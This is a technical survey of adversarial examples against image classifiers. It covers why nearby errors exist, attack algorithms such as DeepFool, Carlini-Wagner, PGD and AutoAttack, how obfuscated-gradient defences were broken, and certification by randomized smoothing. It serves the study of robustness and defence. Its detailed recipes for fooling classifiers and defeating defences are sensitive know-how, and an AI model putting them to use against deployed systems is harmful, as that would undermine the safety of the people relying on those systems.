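Later results fit less well with the idea of one shared linear classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that changes made with ordinary networks transfer poorly to other architectures, except between close relatives such as a small and a large vision transformer. Changes made with adversarially trained networks transfer much more widely. This is compatible with a link between linearity and transfer, since adversarial training also makes the boundary flatter. But *Defense That Attacks* attributes the difference to adversarially trained networks relying more on meaningful parts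 of the image, which other networks also use.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, point out that even an inaccurate network can produce changes that fool an accurate one, and conclude that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain why attacks transfer. In their model, a classifier's score is the product of a factor for the class and the factor (r − d)/(r + d), where d is the distance from the learned data manifold. The second factor turns negative when d exceeds r, which reverses the answer even if the first factor is right. In this model, an attacker with a poor source network can succeed just by leaving the manifold.

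The reversal is an assumption of the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the effect of random noise. Noise moves an image almost entirely off the manifold, yet noise of the same size as an adversarial change seldom changes the classification. The model could avoid this conflict only if the learned shape extended far from the manifold in most directions.

The linear account can explain the inaccurate source without any reversal. In the brightness example, a classifier trained on only 500 photographs per class gets 70% of its signs right and labels fewer than two in three photographs correctly. A change made with this classifier still moves the score of the one trained on 5,000 per class by 0.35, three times the average cat's score.

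Neither account predicts which pairs of real networks will share their errors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, for programs that detect faked images of people, this depends on the attack as well as the pair. Whether the two detectors had the same underlying architecture mattered most for one attack, while their pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A detector may therefore withstand a transferred attack only because the attack was made with an unsuitable source network. An attacker can reduce the risk of choosing an unsuitable source by using several at once. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images made with a group of public CLIP models fooled commercial AI systems whose weights are secret.

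## Why one nearby error is enough for an attacker

An attack succeeds if it finds a single misclassified image close enough to the original. Frozen weights, overfitting and reliance on faint differences can each produce such an image, and the attacker doesn't need to know which of them did. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't rule one out, because accuracy measures how often the network misclassifies those photographs, not how close the nearest misclassified image is to each one.

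### Two measures of the error set

There are two ways to measure the error set E. One is the probability μ(E) that a new photograph from the same source as the training images falls inside it. Test accuracy estimates 1 − μ(E), so if a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, μ(E) is about 5%. The other measure is d(x, E), the distance from a given image x to the nearest error. Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which d(x, E) exceeds the allowed limit ε.

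A small error set can still be close to almost every image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) compares two hypothetical error sets for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The first lies far out in a direction where the digits vary a lot. It contains 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. The second lies in a direction where the digits hardly vary. It contains only 0.01% of them, but the average distance is 0.084. A classifier with the second error set would make a hundredth as many mistakes on the test set, yet an attacker could fool it with changes that are, on average, 78 times smaller.

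The defender and the attacker have exactly opposite conditions to meet. For an image x with label y and a classifier f, they are:

- Defender: f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Attacker: f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an image can take 17 brightness levels, unless it is close to black or white. That makes 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images around one photograph. If a defender tests a million of them at random and finds no error, the error rate across all the images is probably below three in a million. A rate below that limit could still mean more than 10³⁷⁷⁴ errors, and the attacker does not search for them at random.

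A network can misclassify an altered image only if that image has a correct label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) assume in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the altered image keeps the original's label, which is reasonable for small changes.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues relate the distance to the nearest error to something much easier to measure, the share of noisy copies of an image that the network misclassifies. Suppose the error set is a half-space whose boundary lies at distance d from a photograph, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The noisy copy is an error when this variable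 exceeds d, so the share of errors is

q = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image. That distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, D, but the length of the noise does, and is typically σ√D. In three dimensions the noise has length 0.17, so a typical noisy copy is closer to the original than the nearest error is. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it has length 5.54, which puts a typical noisy copy about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

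Reducing the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. In noise with σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error, to 0.48. Cutting it further, to one in a billion, increases the distance to 0.60.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies became errors, then used an iterative gradient attack to look for the nearest error. If the formula held, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. For most images it was close to this, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. Adversarial training and training on noise each increased both quantities, but adversarial training mainly increased the distance,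 while noise training mainly increased the noise level. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where errors were further away than predicted.

These distances are only upper limits, because an attack can miss the nearest error. For example, with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to end in any wrong class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle. If the indri region were a half-space, 38% of the noisy copies would fall inside it. So either the network often mistakes noisy copies of this panda for an indri, or the boundary there bends sharply towards the photograph.

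The formula also fails for an adversarially trained MNIST network. This network resists small changes better than an ordinary one, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it classifies only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It appears to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white at a threshold. Small changes rarely cross the threshold but large ones do, so the score is far from linear.

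For noisy images, though, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the distance to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the error set. Of all sets with the same probability under normal noise, a half-space has the fewest points close to it. If a network misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(q), the same expression as before. Ford and colleagues estimated this median from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and all five of their networks were already close to the limit, so a defender could push errors further from noisy images only by making the network misclassify fewer of those images.

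The theorem applies to noisy copies of a photograph, not to the original. A network could misclassify every image more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 photograph and none nearer. Noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always moves an image between 5.3 and 5.8, and about 1% of noisy copies end up beyond 5.71. The error rate is the same as in the earlier example, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, but the original photograph is 5.71 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. Real networks do have errors close to clean photographs, but this is a finding about their boundaries and doesn't follow from geometry alone.

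### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so it is hard to prove how the error rate on them limits the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues therefore invented a task with a simple distribution, in a paper first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

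"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. The search for errors then started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on it, so every error found was a valid input with a known label. The nearest errors were on average 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

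A simpler network helps to explain how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range.

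For example, suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so all of them are wrong. At a random point on the inner sphere, each half of the coordinates contributes about half of the squared length. The sum is then about 0.8, which is below 1, so the network correctly answers "inner". It makes an error only if the first half contributes more than three quarters of the squared length, which happens at about one in 10¹⁷ random points. An attacker can cause this error by rotating the point 15 degrees, which moves it a distance of only 0.26.

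Training does not reliably remove such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with every coefficient correct. Training then lowered the average loss but pushed coefficients out of the correct range, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors with their attack. This can happen because errors this rare contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

They also prove a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. Among all error sets that cover the same share μ of the inner sphere, the one with the greatest average distance from the rest is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore begins at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n above the equator, and in high dimensions nearly all points are close to the equator. The average distance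 to an error is then at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area begins at height 0.98, close to the pole, but in 500 dimensions it begins at height 0.10. Even with an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error in 500 dimensions is at most 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit, so the networks' boundaries were not unusually bad for their error rates. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

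Errors are avoidable despite the limit. With 50 million training points, the simpler network learned all its coefficients correctly and had no errors. The limit also doesn't carry over directly to images. An ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. The first of the two hypothetical half-spaces has a similar error rate, but its average distance is five times as large. An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't by itself force errors on MNIST to be as close as they are.

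### Are nearby errors inevitable?

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) looked for limits that would hold for many kinds of data. They started from a property called concentration of measure. A distribution has this property if nearly all of its probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of that probability. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is an example, since nearly every point is close to any given hemisphere.

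Any classifier with a fixed error rate on such a distribution, say 1%, has errors close to most inputs. Because the distribution is concentrated, there is a small distance b such that less than 1% of the probability lies farther than b from any set holding at least half of it. The points farther than b from every error can't be such a set, because the errors hold 1% of the probability and all lie farther than b from those points. The points within b of an error must therefore hold more than half the probability, so nearly all inputs lie within b of them, and within 2b of an error.

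The result applies to inputs made of n independent parts, where changing a number of parts proportional to √n is enough to reach an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related geometry to untrained convolutional networks. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the distribution of images is concentrated in this sense.

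Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that holds even for a classifier with no errors on unaltered images. They treat images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, where uniform noise has a density of 1. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

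1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

In the original paper, this exponent is twice as large as it should be. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the error.

The proof uses the same geometry as before. The rest of the cube fills at least half the volume, so only a tiny volume is further than ε from it, and a class with limited density can't have much probability there. For uniform noise, a change of length 2 is enough to reach the rest of the cube from all but about three images in ten million. That length is less than a tenth of the typical distance between two random CIFAR-10-sized images.

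For photographs, the guarantee depends on U. If the images of a class used only half of the brightness range at each of the 3,072 values, they would fit in a box with a volume of 2⁻³⁰⁷², and U would be at least 10⁹²⁵. The formula would then give no guarantee until ε reached 26, which is more than the distance between two random images. When ε instead limits the largest change to any value, this form of the bound is below zero at 8/255, even for uniform noise, so it gives no guarantee there either.

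Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. Suppose a classifier gives one label to a whole ball of radius 1, and an attacker can move any point by up to 0.01. The points that the attacker cannot move out of the ball form a smaller ball of radius 0.99. In 3,072 dimensions, it has less than one ten-trillionth of the original volume, so a class is safe only if it lies almost entirely inside the smaller ball. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise slightly altered photographs well, which suggests that natural images do occupy such small volumes.

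They call this property "concentration", which is easily confused with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localisation". Localisation and concentration of measure have nearly opposite implications for an attacker, because concentration of measure puts most inputs close to an error, whereas localisation allows a classifier to keep its errors away from them.

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to lie far enough apart. A robust classifier then exists, and it gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class. In one of their examples, all of one class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point on a high-dimensional sphere, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over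 the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two, and an attacker with a step of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the first class across it and practically none of the second. The bound that Shafahi and colleagues derive for the sphere is useless here because the density has no maximum. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but they give no general method for finding one.

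### Image resolution and the choice of the wrong class

If high-dimensional geometry causes adversarial examples, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the image width doubles the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier, which is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's measurements on enlarged digits. Networks with ordinary training still became easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the required change doubled as predicted.

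Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over a larger volume.

Enlarging digits adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues began with large images and shrank them to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten image generators. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures, including ResNet50 and a classifier built on CLIP. Each architecture came in an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version and two versions that filtered the input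 first, one by JPEG compression and one by denoising, which made 192 networks in all.

The researchers first checked whether the classes were localised. For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions of greatest variance, and expressed its volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of values per image. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ = 0.80, the bound for the cube gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per value exceeds about 0.25, which is more than the mean squared difference of 0.17 between two images of random noise. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes of between about a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

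The exact volumes are less certain than the conclusion. A box in n dimensions needs more than n images to have any volume, so the researchers expanded about 300 seed photographs per class to at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and filtering them. They did not measure the distance between classes, which they consider intractable to measure for real images. Their results therefore undermine the proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable, but do not show that a robust classifier exists.

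They then measured the smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives their mean squared errors as a typical change per value, in brightness levels out of 256, and as an L2 distance. Each figure is for the most robust network at that resolution.

| Images | Per value, 64 pixels wide | Per value, 400 pixels wide | L2 distance, 64 pixels wide | L2 distance, 400 pixels wide |
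|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as resolution increases. This is true when measured by the change per value, which determines how visible the attack is. The total distance increased, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 expected if the larger images were only enlarged copies. The attack changes the values in the largest AI-generated images by less than half a brightness level on average, so rounding them to 8 bits would probably undo much of it.

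An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) object that concentration of measure can't explain why this is possible, since it shows only that some other class is near. They add that it can't show even that if natural images lie deep inside the region that the network assigns to their class. They argue instead from the number of pixels changed. A network with m classes has m outputs, so changing about m pixels gives an attacker enough freedom to steer all the outputs towards those of any other image. On MNIST, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways turned a digit into any other digit with high confidence. However, their analysis lets pixel values go outside the valid range, and the changes to each pixel can be large.

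Forcing a network to predict a chosen wrong class took only moderately more L2 distance than causing any error. At 400 pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' figures imply that a targeted attack needed 1.5 to 2 times the distance of an unrestricted one on average, and 1.8 to 2.5 times for the hardest class. This ratio fell as resolution increased for seeds and food, but not for AI-generated pictures.

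They also prove that the extra distance needed is at most about √(ln(1/V)/π), where V is the share of the cube that the network assigns to the target class. This bound is 0.86 for a class that fills a tenth of the cube and 1.5 for one that fills a thousandth, whatever the resolution. But the proof assumes the limited density that their own measurements contradict. Networks also label random noise unevenly, which suggests that a class may occupy far less of the cube than one might expect.

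Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether larger images are easier to attack because of the geometry of the data or because of how deep networks work. Training seems at least partly responsible, since ordinary training made the enlarged digits more vulnerable than they had to be. With photographs, though, larger images were easier to attack even after adversarial training. Photographs gain fine detail as resolution increases, so part of the trend may come from networks relying on fainter differences.

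## How an attack finds a nearby misclassified point

The distance to the nearest error is hard to compute. A deep network divides the input space into far too many linear regions to check them all, so attackers and researchers search for errors instead, mostly by following gradients. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance exactly, and several attacks on networks start from that formula.

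### The exact distance in a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image the label y. Let zₖ be the logit of class k and wₖ its vector of weights. The gap between y and a rival class k closes fastest in the direction wₖ − w_y, at a rate of ‖wₖ − w_y‖₂ per unit of L2 distance. The boundary with class k is therefore at a distance of

(z_y − zₖ) / ‖wₖ − w_y‖₂

and the nearest error lies just across the closest of these boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive this formula and its counterpart for the L∞ norm, which divides by the sum of the absolute weight differences:

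(z_y − zₖ) / ‖wₖ − w_y‖₁

Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 2, so the softmax gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The L2 norm of the weight difference from the top class is 4 for the second class and 10 for the third. The distance to the boundary with each class is the logit gap divided by this norm, which is 2/4 = 0.5 for the second class and 3/10 = 0.3 for the third. The nearest error is therefore in the third class, even though the second is more likely.

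The order can change with the norm. Suppose the image has 3,072 values and the runner-up's weight difference has the same absolute value at all of them. Those absolute values add up to 4 × √3072 ≈ 222. If the third class's weight difference is nonzero at only 100 values, with the same absolute value at each, the sum is 10 × √100 = 100. The runner-up is then nearer under the L∞ norm, at a distance of 2/222 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels, compared with 3/100 = 0.03, or 7.7 levels, for the third class.

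### Repeating the linear step

The DeepFool algorithm applies the formula to a network in repeated steps. At the current image, it computes the logits and their gradients, treats the network as if it were linear, and moves to the nearest of the resulting boundaries. Because the network is not linear, the new point usually still has the original label or lies slightly off the true boundary. The algorithm repeats the step from each new point until the label changes.

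For example, suppose the correct class leads by 3 − 4t + t² at a distance t along the search direction, so the boundary is at t = 1. At the start, the lead is 3 and falls at a rate of 4, which gives a first step of 0.75. At t = 0.75, the lead is 0.56 and falls at a rate of 2.5, so the second step adds 0.225. A third step reaches t = 0.9997. Such steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02.

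In experiments, DeepFool needed fewer than three steps to change the classification for most networks. For GoogLeNet, the average change had an L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of the images, so relying on it would have overestimated the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about 25.

A weak attack can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images made with the fast gradient sign method and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. The benefit looked larger when they measured it with that same method than with DeepFool. DeepFool also showed a loss of robustness after the first pass that the weaker method did not.

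DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, because each step moves to whichever boundary looks nearest from the current point and the search never goes back to try another direction.

### Minimising distance and misclassification together

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the search into a single minimisation. For a chosen target class t, they look for the change δ that minimises

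‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, max_{k≠t} zₖ(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ))

The first term is the squared length of the change. The second measures how far the target class's score is below the highest class score, and it is zero once the target's score reaches the highest. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

In the linear example with three classes, moving a distance r straight towards the third class leaves that class trailing by 3 − 10r, so the sum is r² + c(3 − 10r). This is smallest at r = 5c, as long as r is below 0.3. With c = 0.03, the search stops halfway to the boundary and finds no error. With c = 0.06 or more, it ends at r = 0.3, the exact distance to the boundary.

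For a network, if c is too large, the search can end at an error much further away than necessary, because the first steps go in the direction that raises the target class's score fastest, almost regardless of how large the change to the image becomes. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. In their comparison of different formulas, they took 10,000 gradient steps for each value of c. They also start from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can get stuck. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each value as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and search over v, which can be any number.

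They compared the result with DeepFool on the same networks. These are the average L2 distances to an error in any wrong class:

| Images | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's estimate of the distance was at least five times too high. The new attack had less of an advantage under the L∞ norm. Repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps gave slightly smaller changes on CIFAR-10, 0.008 compared with 0.009 for the new attack. On ImageNet, both attacks needed an average change of only about 0.004, or one brightness level.

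### Searching a ball of fixed size

Many tests ask only whether an error exists within a set limit ε. For this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recommend projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)))

Each round takes a step of size α that raises the loss J, and the projection Π then brings the image back inside the limit. Under the L∞ norm, the projection clips every value. If ε is eight brightness levels and a value starts at 100, it can move only between 92 and 108. With α equal to two levels, the value reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps its sign, but it can move back if the sign changes. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it to 108 in one step and stopped.

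PGD usually starts from a random point inside the ball, and researchers repeat it from other starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were similar. Some of the changes to the image pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image, so one linear step from there would not have found them. Mądry and colleagues conjecture from the similar losses that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

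PGD is less reliable than this conjecture suggests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the fixed step size and the loss function are common causes of failure. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

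The trouble with the usual loss is that its gradient depends on the scale of the logits. If we multiply the logits 5, 3 and 2 by 100, the network still gives the same labels, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the gap between the first and second logits by the gap between the first and third:

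−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

For a correctly classified image with these three logits, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 2) ≈ −0.67 before and after the multiplication. It rises toward zero as the second-largest logit approaches the largest.

Croce and Hein combined four searches into AutoAttack. The first two run Auto-PGD, once with the usual loss and once with a version of the new loss aimed at nine target classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than any such change within the limit. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes how it restarts from random points at half the distance of the best error found so far. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered images, guided only by the network's outputs.

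Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two of the classifiers, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

An attacker without access to the weights can run Square Attack on its own. Or the attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and rely on the target misclassifying the same images.

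### Which wrong class to try

Searching for each wrong class separately takes time, so AutoAttack tries only the nine with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet. In the three-class example, an attacker who tried only the runner-up would find the error at 0.5 and miss the one at 0.3, so the attack would fail if the limit were 0.4.

MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, chooses its target classes by linear distance at the original image instead of by logits. It considers the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine that appear nearest. DeepFool also uses linear distance but chooses the class again at every step. MALT chooses once, which works only if the network is nearly linear at the mesoscopic scale.

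In two of the MALT paper's examples, AutoAttack failed on an ImageNet photograph, but MALT found images misclassified as the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Across nine adversarially trained networks, MALT fooled each network on every image on which AutoAttack had succeeded. It lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most a further 0.07 percentage points, and for one network it did not lower it at all. Speed is the more practical gain, since MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In timed runs, it was about five times faster on ImageNet and three to four times faster on CIFAR-100. Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 did not change the robust accuracy of the network tested.

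Carlini and Wagner had found some evidence of near-linearity in ordinary networks too. They followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to an adversarial example and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. But a curve can pass this test without being close to linear. Between 0 and 1, t² has a correlation of 0.97 with t, although its slope at 0 is zero and a linear approximation there would predict no increase.

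### Failed searches

The distance to a misclassified point that an attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and a better search can only lower that bound. If an attack finds no error, one may still exist where the search did not look, so the failure does not establish a minimum distance. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

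An attack can fail even when there is a misclassified point nearby, as defensive distillation shows. This defence trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Both networks divide their logits by a large temperature, such as 100, during training, but the second stops doing so once it is trained. Its inventors reported that the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner reproduced it and found errors for every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to the nearest wrong class was 0.36, compared with 0.17 without the defence.

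The defence had mostly disabled the gradient. The second network learned to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate for the division. Once the division was gone, its probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss usually rounded to zero, which left attacks that relied on this gradient without a direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's objective avoids the problem by using the logits directly.

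The same thing happened with many later defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, none of which came with a proof of robustness. Seven of the nine relied on hiding useful gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven were for CIFAR-10, and their accuracies fell to between 0% and 9% when each was tested on its own under a limit of about 8/255.

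Athalye and colleagues distinguish defences by how they hide the gradient. Some first pass the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels, since a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Because rounding barely changes the image, an attacker can include it when computing the logits and ignore it when computing the gradient. Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so that each gradient points in a different direction. An attacker can average the gradients over many random alterations. Some defences process the image in a long loop whose gradient becomes too large or too small to use, and an attacker can bypass the loop by rewriting the problem in different variables.

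Signs of hidden gradients often include one large step working better than many small ones, attacks without gradients beating attacks with them, and random sampling finding errors that gradient attacks miss. Attacks should also succeed more often as the allowed change grows, and succeed every time when there is no limit, since an attacker could then replace the entire photograph. Researchers began to use these signs as a checklist for new defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the signs might not cover every case.

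Region classification, a defence based on voting, failed in a related way. It classifies many slightly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. This works well against errors just across the boundary, because most nearby points are still on the correct side. On 100 CIFAR-10 images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 71%. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) then introduced an attack that searches for a change that fools the network on 20 points at once, the altered image and 19 shifted copies of it. This attack reduced accuracy under region classification to 5%, with changes only 37% larger, at an average L2 distance of about 0.25 instead of 0.18.

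### A lower bound from noisy votes

To show that no error lies within some distance, one needs a proof. Randomised smoothing provides one for a classifier that decides by vote, much like region classification but with normally distributed noise. Every noisy copy of the image gets a label from an ordinary network, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the second most common. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the vote cannot change for any alteration with an L2 length below

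R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

If σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", then R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. No attack can change the vote with a perturbation smaller than R.

The proof compares the network with the worst case. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes from this move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of "cat" votes falls to

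Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.25 lowers the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 0.58 lowers it to 50% at worst, where the result of the vote can change. The half-space formula for errors in noise also gives 0.58. For an ordinary network, that formula only estimates the distance to the nearest error, but for the vote it gives a guaranteed minimum. The network whose classifications are counted as votes can still have an error much closer to the photograph.

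We don't know p_A exactly, so we estimate it from samples. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which one batch of noisy copies determines the most common label and a second gives a lower confidence limit for p_A. If all 1,000 copies in the second batch are labelled "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the radius rises only to 0.95.

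This makes certification so slow that, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. *LipNeXt* also lists the probabilistic guarantee as a drawback. The chance of certifying an image that has an error within the radius is typically kept below 0.1%, but even that may be too high for some security uses.

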